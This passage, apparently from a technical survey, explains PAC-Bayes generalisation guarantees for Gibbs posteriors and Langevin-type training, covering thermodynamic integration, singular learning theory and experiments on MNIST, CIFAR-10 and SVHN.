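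This formula comes from optimising the linear bound's free parameter, which must be fixed before seeing the sample. The optimisation is valid if an upper limit on the initial loss is known in advance. Otherwise, one can use the square-root form of Maurer's bound, which has log(2√n/δ) in place of log(1/δ). This adds six nats and leaves the gap at 0.186. Maurer's bound itself is tighter when the training error is small. With a training error of 0.03 and β = 6,000, it limits the expected error to 0.139, compared with 0.216 for the square-root form.

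| Result | Effect of running time | Other main dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Raginsky and colleagues | Informative only near convergence; eventually grows at a fixed step size | Number of weights and spectral gap, possibly exponential in β + d |
| Mou and colleagues, stability | Grows as √T | √β/n and the largest difference between gradients |
| Mou and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | Levels off after a time of order βσ² | Gradient norms along the path |
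| Negrea and colleagues | Adds a term at each step | Gradient incoherence |
| Farghly and Rebeschini | Levels off | Step size and √d; usually exponential in β |
| Futami and Fujisawa | Levels off | Gradient differences; exponential in β |
| Harel and colleagues | None | β times the initial loss |

Early in training, the path integral can be the smaller of the two PAC-Bayes bounds. For noiseless descent, it equals β/2 times the decrease in the loss, which is half the bound from the second-law argument. In the example with curvatures summing to 100, the path integral becomes the larger bound after about 4,200 steps near the minimum.

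### Matching the weight decay to the starting weights

If the run starts from some other distribution p₀, the same derivation gives

KL(p_t‖π) ≤ KL(p₀‖π) + β[L̂(p₀) − L̂(p_t)]

The prior here is the distribution that the weight decay implies, so the first term measures the mismatch between regularisation and initialisation. For 471,000 Gaussian weights, an initial variance 10% above the prior's makes this term about 1,100 nats. An initial variance twice the prior's makes it 72,000 nats, enough to make the bound vacuous for 60,000 examples. If only one layer is mismatched, only that layer's weights add to the term.

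The matching weight-decay coefficient is 1/(βσ²). For a layer of width 256 with an initial variance of 1/256, it is 0.004 at β = 60,000 and 0.04 at β = 6,000. Harel and colleagues describe this regularisation as small and found that it had no significant effect on practical timescales. But 0.04 is far above the 0.0005 that practitioners often use, so a strong guarantee may require unusually strong weight decay.

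The weight decay alone does not explain the guarantee. Harel and colleagues prove that constant-depth networks with similarly small weights and a number of parameters proportional to m can fit any labelling of m suitably chosen points.

### A known stationary distribution

The proof also needs the stationary distribution to have Gibbs form relative to the prior. A small divergence from the prior at the start and at the end is not enough. Harel and colleagues construct a process whose initial and final predictors do not depend on the data, but whose predictor after one step has a generalisation gap that does not shrink as the sample grows. The divergence of the stationary distribution from the initial one is only log 2 nats, but the reverse divergence is infinite because the stationary distribution gives zero probability to some of the initial predictors. A Gibbs posterior with a finite loss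 avoids this, because exp(−βL̂) is never zero.

For SGD, nobody knows the stationary distribution in general. Harel and colleagues do solve some cases in which isotropic noise fades as the loss falls. If the temperature is (L̂(θ) + α)/β and the weights stay inside a box, the stationary density is proportional to (L̂(θ) + α)^(−β−1), and the limit on the divergence becomes

(β + 1) × average under π of log(1 + L̂(θ)/α)

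For β = 6,000, α = 0.01 and an average initial loss of 0.693, this is at most 25,500 nats. The temperature falls to 1/600,000 as the loss approaches zero. Keeping it that low throughout would raise the limit to 416,000 nats.

### Finite steps and changing temperatures

SGLD with independently drawn minibatches is also a time-invariant Markov process, but its stationary distribution is not exactly the Gibbs posterior and is usually unknown, so the partition function no longer cancels against a known density. Adding an accept–reject step restores the Gibbs posterior as the stationary distribution, and the guarantee then holds for any step size and any number of steps.

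Changing the temperature during training breaks time-invariance, but the general inequality still applies to each stage separately. The total divergence is then at most the sum, over stages, of β times the fall in the average loss. The weight-decay coefficient must change with β so that the prior stays the same. Suppose a run lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.10 at β = 6,000 and then to 0.03 at β = 60,000. The divergence is at most 3,558 + 4,200 = 7,758 nats, which gives a gap of at most 0.25. Running at β = 60,000 throughout would raise these limits to 39,780 nats and 0.58.

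### Choosing when to stop

The PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so it covers p_t at every time t, even if we choose t after seeing the sample. But if the stopping time depends on the individual run, for example if each run stops when its training loss first falls below 0.05, runs stop at different times, and the distribution of the stopped weights need not equal p_t for any t.

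Harel and colleagues also give a bound for the weights from a single run at a fixed time. It replaces the average initial loss with the largest possible initial loss. By the union bound, choosing any one of 100 saved checkpoints adds only log 100, or 4.6 nats. The single-run bound requires the initial loss to have an upper limit, which cross-entropy with Gaussian weights generally lacks. Benjamin Dupuis and colleagues have bounds that cover all times in a run simultaneously, but these grow with the length of the run.

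### Small-network experiments

Harel and colleagues trained networks with SGLD on image datasets, dividing the classes into two groups to make the tasks binary. For MNIST, they used four hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 128 units, a step size of 0.01 and 60 epochs. The bounds hold with 99% confidence, and the last column gives the training error plus the bound on the gap.

| β | Training error | Test error | Bound on the gap | Limit on the error |
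|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03n | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.212 |
| 0.15n | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.234 | 0.283 |
| 0.4n | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.381 | 0.409 |
| 0.7n | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.504 | 0.525 |
| n | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.603 | 0.619 |
| 2n | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| No noise | 0.0001 | 0.023 | above 1 | above 1 |

The tightest bound was for a convolutional network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. At the strongest noise (β of about 0.01n), the training error was 0.075 and the bound on the gap was 0.059. The bound on the test error was therefore 0.134, and the measured test error was 0.103. These runs used finite steps without an accept-reject correction, so the continuous-time theorem does not strictly apply to them.

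### Why a small gap can accompany a large error

The theorem bounds the gap between training and expected error, and noise can reduce this gap by raising the training error. At β = 0 the weights follow the prior, so the gap is zero on average, but a binary classifier performs at chance. On MNIST, the run without noise had the largest gap and also the lowest test error. On Fashion-MNIST, noise raised the test error less. Between β = 0.7n and no noise, the training error fell from 0.057 to 0.025, but the test error stayed between 0.067 and 0.069.

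When the labels are random, the expected error is one half. With n = 60,000, β = 6,000 and an initial loss of 0.693, the average training error must then stay above 0.31 with 95% confidence over the sample, however long training runs and even if the network has enough parameters to memorise every label. At β = n, the limit on the gap between expected and training error is 0.59, which would permit complete memorisation.

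The bound on the gap does not establish whether the training error can also be low on a real task. Harel and colleagues answer this for linear regression with d weights, where the noise adds about d/(2β) to the training loss. The added loss is small when β is much larger than d, and the bound on the gap is small when β is much smaller than n. With 100 weights and β = 6,000, the noise adds 0.008. With 471,000 equally curved directions at the same β, the formula would give an added loss of 39. The number of weights can therefore still determine the final error, even though it does not appear in the bound on the gap.

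## How small is the minimum, and can it be computed?

The Gibbs posterior minimises the linear bound, but the size of that minimum depends on the free energy, −(1/β)·log Z, where Z is an average over the whole prior.

Drawing weights from the prior and averaging exp(−βL̂) works only for small problems. Nearly all of the average comes from the region the Gibbs posterior occupies, and a draw from the prior lands there with probability roughly exp(−KL(Gibbs‖π)). For one small MNIST network discussed below, this KL divergence is about 1,170 nats, so landing in that region once would take around 10⁵⁰⁸ draws.

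Any other posterior gives an upper limit on the minimum free energy. A Gaussian fitted to the data therefore yields a valid guarantee, but it does not show how much lower the minimum is.

### The area under the training-loss curve

Write ℓ(β) for the average training loss under the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature β. Differentiating −log Z with respect to β gives

d(−log Z)/dβ = (average under π of L̂(θ)·exp(−βL̂(θ)))/Z = ℓ(β)

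At β = 0, Z is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so

−log Z = integral from 0 to β of ℓ(γ) dγ

This formula, called thermodynamic integration, replaces one infeasible average over the prior with ordinary averages at a series of temperatures. Dividing by β gives the free energy as the average of ℓ between 0 and β. If every estimate of ℓ is off by 0.01, the free energy is also off by 0.01.

The free-energy identity then gives the divergence:

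KL(Gibbs‖π) = −log Z − βℓ(β) = integral from 0 to β of [ℓ(γ) − ℓ(β)] dγ

This is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final level. The slope of the curve is minus the variance of the training loss under the Gibbs posterior, so the curve never rises. For the four classifiers at β = 100, the curve starts at 0.255, ends at 0.1024 and averages 0.1126. The area is therefore 100 × (0.1126 − 0.1024), or 1.02 nats, as in the earlier table.

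Physicists have long used this formula, and statisticians use it to estimate the marginal likelihood, as *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) describes. Maurer and colleagues note that research on generalisation had largely overlooked it, and use it to build a bound for low temperatures.

### A case with a closed form

Take a single weight θ with training loss ½θ² and a standard Gaussian prior. The Gibbs posterior at γ is proportional to exp(−(1 + γ)θ²/2), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(1 + γ). Its average loss is

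ℓ(γ) = 1/(2(1 + γ))

The area under this curve is −log Z = ½·log(1 + β). Subtracting βℓ(β) gives

KL(Gibbs‖π) = ½·[log(1 + β) − β/(1 + β)]

The earlier formula for two Gaussians with the same centre gives the same expression when the variance ratio is 1/(1 + β). At β = 99, −log Z is 2.303 and the divergence is 1.808 nats.

In practice we know the curve at only a few temperatures, and their spacing affects the estimate of −log Z. The table gives estimates at β = 99 using ten intervals. The left-hand sum uses the curve's height at the start of each interval, and the trapezium rule averages the heights at both ends.

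| Spacing of the temperatures | Left-hand sum | Trapezium rule | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in β | 6.29 | 3.84 | 2.303 |
| Equal ratios of 1 + β | 2.92 | 2.38 | 2.303 |

The curve falls fastest near β = 0, so the temperatures need to be closest together there. A left-hand sum never underestimates the area, because the curve never rises, but the trapezium rule can. Suppose 1% of the prior has a loss of 0 and the rest has a loss of 1. Between β = 0 and β = 4.6, ℓ falls from 0.99 to 0.50 along a curve that bulges upwards. The trapezium rule gives an area of 3.42, but the true area is 3.91.

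### Sampling the Gibbs posterior of a small network

Dziugaite and Roy optimised a Gaussian posterior in 2017, and most later work on neural networks has done the same. For independent Gaussian weights, the divergence is a sum of terms

½·[s²/σ² + (m − m₀)²/σ² − 1 − log(s²/σ²)]

where m and s are a weight's posterior mean and standard deviation, and m₀ and σ are those of the prior. One can compute this exactly, differentiate it and draw as many independent samples as needed.

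Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, estimated how much tighter the guarantee becomes without the restriction to Gaussians. They used the bound

L(ρ) ≤ 2L̂(ρ) + 2[KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√n/δ)]/n

which is a looser form of Maurer's bound, and whose minimiser is the Gibbs posterior at β = n. Their training loss was cross-entropy with predicted probabilities cut off at 0.0001, divided by 9.21 to keep it between 0 and 1. Measured in ordinary cross-entropy, β is therefore n/9.21, or about 6,500 for 60,000 images, so this is not the Bayes posterior.

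They sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each weight a random momentum and follows the motion of a frictionless particle over the loss surface. After 50 to 750 small gradient steps, an accept–reject test determines whether to keep the end point. The proposals move much further than Langevin proposals, but every step computes a gradient on the whole training set. On full MNIST, seven temperatures with four chains of 5,000 samples each require at least seven million of these full-batch gradients.

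The tasks were separating odd from even digits, classifying digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and classifying full-size digits. The networks had 15,742, 43,018 and 118,282 weights. Each prior was a Gaussian with variance 0.03 per weight, centred on random values chosen without using the data. The four chains agreed closely in both their weights and their predictions. This is reassuring, but they could all have missed the same regions.

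### Three ways to restore a high-probability statement

Computing a PAC-Bayes bound requires the posterior's exact training loss and its exact divergence from the prior, but sampling only gives estimates of them. When samples are independent, a standard inequality limits the error of their average. Successive samples from a Markov chain are correlated, so this inequality doesn't apply, and Ujváry and colleagues tried three alternatives.

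The simplest approach was to keep 1,000 to 3,000 of the 19,800 samples, spaced far enough apart to be nearly uncorrelated, and treat them as independent. This last step is not rigorous, because uncorrelated samples can still be dependent.

They also used a confidence interval from Jeffrey Rosenthal that allows correlated samples. It uses all the samples and gives the tightest results, but its 95% coverage holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. It also needs hard-to-check assumptions about the bias and variance of the estimates.

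The most cautious method avoids estimating Z. Let Q be the distribution the chains really sample and G the fitted Gaussian. Writing the free-energy identity for both and eliminating log Z gives

KL(Q‖π) ≤ βL̂(G) + KL(G‖π)

provided that KL(Q‖Gibbs) ≤ KL(G‖Gibbs) + βL̂(Q). The chains may therefore be somewhat further from the Gibbs posterior than the Gaussian is. Only the training error of Q still has to come from its samples.

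For odd and even digits with all 60,000 images, the three methods give upper bounds of 10.8%, 7.0% and 11.8% on the error rate. For the Gaussian, the same methods give 16.4%, 14.5% and 16.4%. The measured test error of the Gibbs samples was 4.2%.

### What the restriction to Gaussians costs

The table gives the limits from Maurer's bound with the first method, as listed in Ujváry's 2023 dissertation, *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, on which the paper is based. The gap is in percentage points, and all other figures except the number of images are percentages.

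| Task | Images | Training error, Gaussian | Training error, Gibbs | Limit, Gaussian | Limit, Gibbs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 30,000 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Odd or even | 60,000 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 5.6 |
| 14 × 14 digits | 30,000 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 0.7 |
| 14 × 14 digits | 60,000 | 13.9 | 7.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Full-size digits | 30,000 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 0.5 |
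| Full-size digits | 60,000 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 22.9 | 17.6 | 5.3 |

The paper gives 20.7% instead of 22.9% for the Gaussian in the last row, which would reduce that gap to 3.1 points. In every row the Gibbs posterior is further from the prior than the Gaussian, but it fits the data well enough to compensate. For odd versus even digits with all the images, the divergence from the prior is about 1,170 nats for the Gibbs posterior and 630 for the Gaussian.

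Two problems affect these gaps, in opposite directions. The first is that the estimated divergence of the Gibbs posterior is probably too high. On half of MNIST, the Gaussian's rescaled cross-entropy plus KL/n is 0.0430 + 0.0199 = 0.0629. The Gibbs posterior minimises this sum, so its own sum cannot be higher, yet the estimated sum is 0.0324 + 0.0428 = 0.0752. If the training loss is right, the divergence estimate is too high by at least 0.0123 per example, or about 370 nats in total. Ujváry and colleagues also suspect an overestimate. Correcting it would lower the limits for the Gibbs posterior and widen the gaps.

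The second problem is that the optimiser did not find the best Gaussian. Doubling the data halves the penalty KL/n for a given posterior, so the lowest attainable sum should fall, but for odd and even digits the sum the optimiser reached rose from 0.036 to 0.038. Keeping the Gaussian fitted to 30,000 images and evaluating it on all 60,000 would give about 0.032, if its test loss is used to estimate its loss on the 30,000 it was not fitted to. Using this Gaussian would also lower the limit on the error rate by about 1.6 percentage points, so part of the 5.6-point gap comes from poor optimisation rather than the Gaussian shape.

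Ujváry also compares these Gaussians with ones Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had fitted to fully connected networks with about 1.2 million weights. The larger network had a lower training error on MNIST, 9.5% against 12.4%, but its divergence was seven times larger, at 0.138 nats per example. Its limit on the error rate was 31.6%.

### Why the minimum depends on more than the number of weights

The one-weight example extends to a network near a minimum of its loss. Suppose the loss is ½·(h₁θ₁² + … + h_dθ_d²) and the prior gives each weight variance σ². Each direction contributes separately, so

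−log Z = ½·[log(1 + βσ²h₁) + … + log(1 + βσ²h_d)]

A direction with substantial curvature adds about ½·log β to −log Z, while a flat direction (h = 0) adds nothing. If all d directions are curved and β grows in proportion to n, −log Z grows like (d/2)·log n. This is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models.

For 471,000 weights with σ²h = 1 and β = 60,000, the divergence would be about 2.4 million nats. Dziugaite and Roy's Gaussian posterior for a network of that size had a divergence of 5,144 nats, less than 1/450 as large. Their guarantee was possible only because the loss hardly changes in most directions in weight space.

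The quadratic formula assumes an isolated minimum. In a neural network, many settings of the weights compute the same function, so the minima form curves and surfaces that can cross one another. Statisticians call such models singular. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes them through the probability V(ε) that a draw from the prior has a loss within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log(1/ε))^(m−1)

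The exponent λ is the real log canonical threshold, and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. In a regular model λ = d/2, and in a singular one it can be much smaller, but never larger. If the minimum loss is zero, Z equals β times the integral of exp(−βε)·V(ε), which gives

−log Z ≈ λ·log β − (m − 1)·log log β + constant

Wang and Yang work through the loss (x² + y²)z², which has three weights. The loss is small when z is small, which restricts one weight and gives an exponent of ½, or when x and y are both small, which restricts two and gives an exponent of 1. The smaller exponent describes the larger region, so λ = ½, compared with d/2 = 3/2. At β = 60,000, the leading term of −log Z is 5.5 nats instead of 16.5.

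### A finite-sample bound with λ in it

Watanabe's expansion holds for a fixed model as the sample grows, with a random remainder of unknown size. Wang and Yang (April 2026) derive a bound that holds for finite samples. It concerns the excess loss R(θ), which is the expected loss of θ minus that of the best weights θ*.

Their main assumption limits how much the excess loss varies between examples. If D is the difference between the losses of θ and θ* on one random example, then for small enough ω,

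average of exp(ω[D − R(θ)]) ≤ exp(ω²K·R(θ)/2)

for some constant K. The fluctuations must therefore shrink as θ approaches the best weights. This holds for squared loss with bounded predictions and noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. It also holds for logistic loss near the optimal predictor, if the outputs are bounded and the probability of each label stays away from 0 and 1. That last condition excludes tasks in which the input fully determines the label.

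With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of R(θ) under the Gibbs posterior is then at most

2/[β(1 − βK/(2n))] × [λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + log(2/δ) + C]

where β/n must be below a limit set by the loss and C does not depend on n. At a fixed ratio of β to n, the bound falls as (log n)/n, faster than the square-root bound does.

The proof uses two PAC-Bayes inequalities, one bounding the expected excess loss by the training excess loss and the other doing the reverse. Combining them replaces the random training loss inside Z with the expected loss. The expected loss is a fixed function of the weights, so λ can be determined from its geometry.

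### Matrix completion and ReLU networks

In matrix completion, the task is to recover a d₁ × d₂ matrix of rank r from noisy observations of some of its entries. The model is a product of a d₁ × H matrix and an H × d₂ matrix, with H larger than r. Wang and Yang calculate λ exactly in this case. When d₁ is much larger than d₂, it is

λ = (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r)/2

For 1,000 users, 20 items, r = 2 and H = 10, λ is 1,090, much smaller than half the number of weights, which is 5,100. However, the constant C in the proof can be of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, and H²(d₁ + d₂) alone is 102,000. With 10,000 observations, λ·log n is about 10,000, so C can be much larger than the term that contains λ.

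For ReLU networks with squared loss, Shuya Nagayasu and Watanabe showed that λ is at most half the number of weights and biases in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the trained network is. A network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output has 61 parameters, so if it can compute the true function, λ is at most 30.5, even if the trained network has a million parameters.

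The result assumes that the trained network can represent the true function exactly. For real images or text, nobody knows how large the smallest such network would be, or whether one exists. The numerical factors are also large. With outputs between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, K is 33, and the best choice of β makes the factor in front of the brackets 4K/n. For n = 60,000 and λ = 30.5, the leading term alone allows an average excess squared error of 0.74, compared with at most 1 for always predicting zero. Wang and Yang do not compute the constant C for networks, and it may depend on the size of the trained network.

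### What remains uncomputed for large networks

The only known way to calculate λ exactly is a procedure from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities, which is intractable in general. Exact values do exist for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. For other networks, researchers estimate a local version of λ by sampling near the trained weights θ*:

λ ≈ β × [average training loss of the samples − L̂(θ*)]

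This follows from the expansion of −log Z, whose derivative with respect to β exceeds the minimum loss by about λ/β. In the one-weight example, βℓ(β) = β/(2(1 + β)), which approaches the correct value of ½ as β grows. In theory, β should be proportional to n/log n, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that other temperatures are more convenient because SGLD behaves better at them.

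Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested such estimates on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where the true values are known. Of five samplers, the most accurate was a version of SGLD that rescales the step for each weight using recent gradient sizes. No existing theorem explains why this works. Standard convergence proofs require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. The squared loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient can grow faster than that, and the unadjusted Langevin algorithm can then diverge.

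Even a perfect local estimate of λ would not give Z, because −log Z is the area under the whole curve ℓ, starting from the prior, and the estimate describes ℓ only at one temperature near one set of weights. The samplers also use a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights, which a standard PAC-Bayes bound does not allow.

Thermodynamic integration covers the whole curve, but each point on it requires a converged sampler. A chain that starts from random weights and stops too soon will usually overestimate the average loss, which only loosens the estimate of the free energy. A chain that starts in a region of unusually low loss and stays there can underestimate the average loss, and the resulting bound may be false. The convergence theorems described earlier are too weak to rule this out for real networks.

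## At what temperature does the guarantee become empty?

A guarantee that depends only on β, the sample size and the initial loss becomes vacuous when β is close to n. It gives the same bound for every labelling of the training set, including random ones, so it cannot be informative at temperatures low enough for a network to memorise random labels. Bounds that use the training loss at several temperatures avoid this problem, but nobody can yet compute them rigorously for a large network.

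### The cost of memorising labels

If n labels are random, any fixed weights of a two-class model predict all of them correctly with probability 2^(−n). The weights that fit every label therefore have a total prior probability of 2^(−n), on average over labellings. A posterior confined to those weights typically has a KL divergence from the prior of at least about n·log 2, or 0.69 nats per example.

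Harel and colleagues limit the divergence to at most β times the initial loss. If the initial cross-entropy is log 2, this limit is n·log 2 at β = n. At zero training error, Maurer's bound on the expected error is 1 − exp(−c), where c is the divergence per example plus a small logarithmic term. This equals one half when c = log 2, so the guarantee is vacuous once β is about n. The square-root form becomes vacuous earlier, at β = 0.72n.

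An idealised memoriser shows how training error behaves around this threshold. Suppose the prior makes every labelling of any set of inputs equally likely, and the Gibbs posterior uses the classification error as its loss. Under the prior, each training example is then an independent coin toss between right and wrong. The Gibbs weights bias each coin separately, so the average training error is

ℓ(β) = 1/(1 + e^(β/n))

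The training error ℓ(β) is 0.27 at β = n, 0.12 at 2n and 0.0003 at 8n. The true error is one half at every temperature, because the training labels carry no information about new inputs. The divergence from the prior is exactly n·kl(ℓ(β)‖½), so Maurer's bound always gives an upper limit on the true error just above one half. With 8,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.501 at β = n and at β = 8n.

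On easy tasks, training error can be low even when β is below the threshold. Harel and colleagues' binary MNIST runs reached a training error below 3% at β = 0.4n, where the guarantee was still informative. Fitting the data almost perfectly required much less noise, at which point the guarantee was vacuous. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) concludes that any bound that is still informative when β exceeds n must depend on the data or their distribution.

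### An area instead of a rectangle

The curve of training loss against β fits inside a rectangle whose area is β times the initial loss. Maurer and colleagues use the area A under the curve itself, from 0 to β, which equals −log Z by the formula in the previous section. At weights θ, the log-density of the Gibbs posterior relative to the prior is then A − βL̂(θ).

Suppose one draw from the Gibbs posterior has a training loss of zero. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw, its expected loss satisfies

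L(θ) ≤ 2[A + log(2√n/δ)]/n

For a draw with a positive training loss, the bound is

L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + √(2L̂(θ)·c) + 2c, where c = [A − βL̂(θ) + log(2√n/δ)]/n

Both formulas have versions for the average over draws, where KL(Gibbs‖π) replaces the log-density. Inverting Maurer's bound numerically gives a tighter result. At zero training loss the limit is 1 − exp(−c), which is less than half of 2c.

Once the training loss reaches zero, raising β adds nothing to A, so the bound stops growing. Suppose a fraction e⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the prior fits 8,000 examples perfectly and all other weights have a training error of one half. The curve stays near 0.5 until β is about 1,000, then drops almost to zero. At β = 64,000 the area is 500 nats, which gives a limit of 0.127 from the simple formula and 0.062 from Maurer's bound. The rectangle has an area of 32,000 nats, which gives a vacuous limit. The idealised memoriser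 also has almost no training error at β = 64,000, but its area is about 5,500 nats.

The training-error curve at higher temperatures distinguishes a task the network has learned from one it has memorised, but training error at low temperature does not. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm* makes the same point in terms of prior volume, showing that the generalisation gap for a single draw shrinks as more of the prior has a similar or smaller training error.

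### Runs that have not converged

Maurer and colleagues also bound the divergence partway through training. For a run that starts from the prior, with p_t again the distribution of its weights at time t, they define

λ_t = KL(p_t‖Gibbs)/KL(π‖Gibbs)

This fraction is 1 at the start and 0 if the run reaches the Gibbs posterior. The free-energy identity then gives

KL(p_t‖π) ≤ λ_t·βL̂(π) + (1 − λ_t)·A

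The limit moves from the rectangle to the area as the run converges. For the diffusion, λ_t never increases, and if a log-Sobolev inequality holds with constant α, λ_t is at most exp(−2αt/β).

Most of the benefit comes late. In the example with an area of 500 nats and a rectangle of 32,000, a run with λ_t = 0.1 has a divergence of at most 3,650 nats and a limit of 0.37 at zero training error. With λ_t = 0.01, these figures fall to 815 nats and 0.10. Computing either limit requires λ_t, which nobody can measure for a network.

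The area has to be estimated too. If the loss is at most 1, replacing each Gibbs posterior with a sampler's distribution can change the estimate by up to the sum of

(spacing between temperatures) × √(KL(sampler‖Gibbs)/2)

A sampler with the same divergence from the Gibbs posterior at every temperature would need that divergence to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats to keep this error below 100 nats at β = 64,000. The guarantee for a single draw is even stricter, because it requires the divergence to be exponentially small in n.

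The known convergence theorems require step sizes near 10⁻⁷ even for a much weaker guarantee. Maurer and colleagues ran at least 4,000 steps per temperature, mostly with a step size of 0.01. Covering the same diffusion time with steps of 10⁻⁷ would take at least 400 million steps per temperature.

### Calibration on random labels

Maurer and colleagues therefore correct their estimates with a heuristic. They train the same network with the same settings on the true labels and on random labels, and estimate the divergence in both cases as the measured area minus β times the final training loss. The true error on two balanced classes of random labels is one half, so they find the smallest factor r such that multiplying the random-label divergence by r keeps Maurer's bound at or above one half at every temperature. They then multiply the true-label divergence by the same r and report the resulting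 bound.

This assumes that sampling errors distort the two divergences in the same proportion. To support this, Maurer and colleagues sketch an argument for Bayesian linear regression, where the divergence and the area each contain a term that grows with log β and a constant that depends on the labels. As β grows, the constants become negligible, so the ratio of the divergences and the ratio of the areas agree. But both ratios then approach 1, so true and random labels have nearly the same divergence. The argument does not cover the networks of interest, where the two divergences differ greatly.

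Another gap is that a guarantee for the true labels needs an upper limit on the divergence, but r comes from a lower limit. Maurer's bound, applied to random labels, shows that the divergence must be large enough to allow an error of one half. The two limits coincide only if the PAC-Bayes bound is tight on random labels. It is tight for the idealised memoriser, but may not be for a network.

The calibrated figures are therefore predictions, not proved bounds. They use only the training data, and none of the reported test errors exceeds its calibrated limit. Across ten random seeds, r was 0.75 ± 0.02 on MNIST and 0.84 ± 0.02 on CIFAR-10. This consistency shows that the procedure is repeatable but does not test its assumption.

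### What the experiments found

Maurer and colleagues trained networks with one to three hidden layers, and two convolutional networks, LeNet-5 and VGG-16, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST and animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They used 2,000 to 8,000 training examples and trained with SGLD, or with full gradients on the smaller samples. They set β to 0, 500 and 1,000, then doubled it repeatedly up to 64,000, which is 8n for 8,000 examples. At that value and sample size, a fully connected network reached a training error of about 0.1 or less on random labels, while the calibrated limit stayed above one half.

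On the true MNIST labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at β = 500 and 0.1 at β = 1,000. It fell more slowly on CIFAR-10, where the networks also generalised less well. The table gives results for 8,000 examples with true labels. All limits are calibrated, and the last column is for ordinary SGD without added noise.

| Task and network | r | Limit at β = 1,000 | Limit at β = 64,000 | Test error at β = 64,000 | Test error, SGD |
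|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 1,000 units | 0.77 | 0.177 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| MNIST, three layers of 500 units | 0.26 | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, two layers of 1,500 units | 0.89 | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10, three layers of 1,000 units | 0.24 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.093 |

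Every limit falls as β rises from 1,000 to 64,000, whereas a guarantee of order √(β/n) would grow eightfold. On each dataset, the limits at β = 1,000 rank the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000. This supports the main idea that high-temperature training error predicts low-temperature generalisation. A ranking within one dataset also depends less on the exact size of the correction.

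Calibration accounts for much of the closeness of the limits. For LeNet-5, r = 0.08, so the uncorrected divergence was about twelve times larger. Without the correction, the limit would rise from 0.038 to about 0.37 if the training error at β = 64,000 was zero, or to about 0.19 if it was 0.01. LeNet-5 also fitted random labels poorly, and a small divergence is enough to raise the limit of such a network to one half. A small r may therefore reflect this failure to memorise as well as any sampling error.

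SGD's test error was below the SGLD limit in all six cases. Maurer and colleagues suggest that guarantees at very low temperature may transfer to SGD, but they have no theorem for this.

They also trained on the full ten-class MNIST task and compared their limits with those of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who optimised Gaussian posteriors for the same architectures. Both used priors independent of the data. The table includes Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' tightest result for each architecture and their result with the lowest test error.

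| Network and method | Training error | Test error | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Gaussian with the tightest limit | 0.0951 | 0.0921 | 0.3155 |
| Fully connected, Gaussian with the lowest test error | 0.0235 | 0.0293 | 0.5516 |
| Fully connected, SGLD | 0.0118 | 0.0338 | 0.2470 |
| Convolutional, Gaussian with the tightest limit | 0.0535 | 0.0513 | 0.2165 |
| Convolutional, Gaussian with the lowest test error | 0.0120 | 0.0154 | 0.3645 |
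| Convolutional, SGLD | 0.0032 | 0.0182 | 0.2025 |

The Gaussian method gave either good accuracy or a tight limit, but not both, while SGLD came close to the best of both. But SGLD's limits are seven and eleven times the test errors, much looser than on the binary tasks. They also rest on unverified sampling, whereas the Gaussian limits are proved. Ujváry's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples gave a lower estimate for this task, 0.176, but for a smaller network and also without a full proof of convergence.

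### The Bayesian choice and noisy labels

The temperature with the tightest guarantee need not give the best predictions. On SVHN, Harel and colleagues' test error stayed between 0.034 and 0.037 for β from 0.4n to 2n, while their upper bound on it rose from 0.39 to 0.84. They also trained a network to compute the parity of three hidden positions in a 70-bit string. It overfitted when β was n² or more and generalised better for β between 1.5n and 12n. With an initial loss of 0.693, their bound on the generalisation gap is already 0.72 at β = 1.5n.

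Label noise favours a smaller β. The rule that Zhu and colleagues study, which multiplies the divergence by a factor λ, gives a Gibbs posterior with

β = (n/λ)·log[(1 − q)/q]

where q is the posterior's own training error. At q = 0.10, the Bayesian choice λ = 1 therefore corresponds to β = 2.2n.

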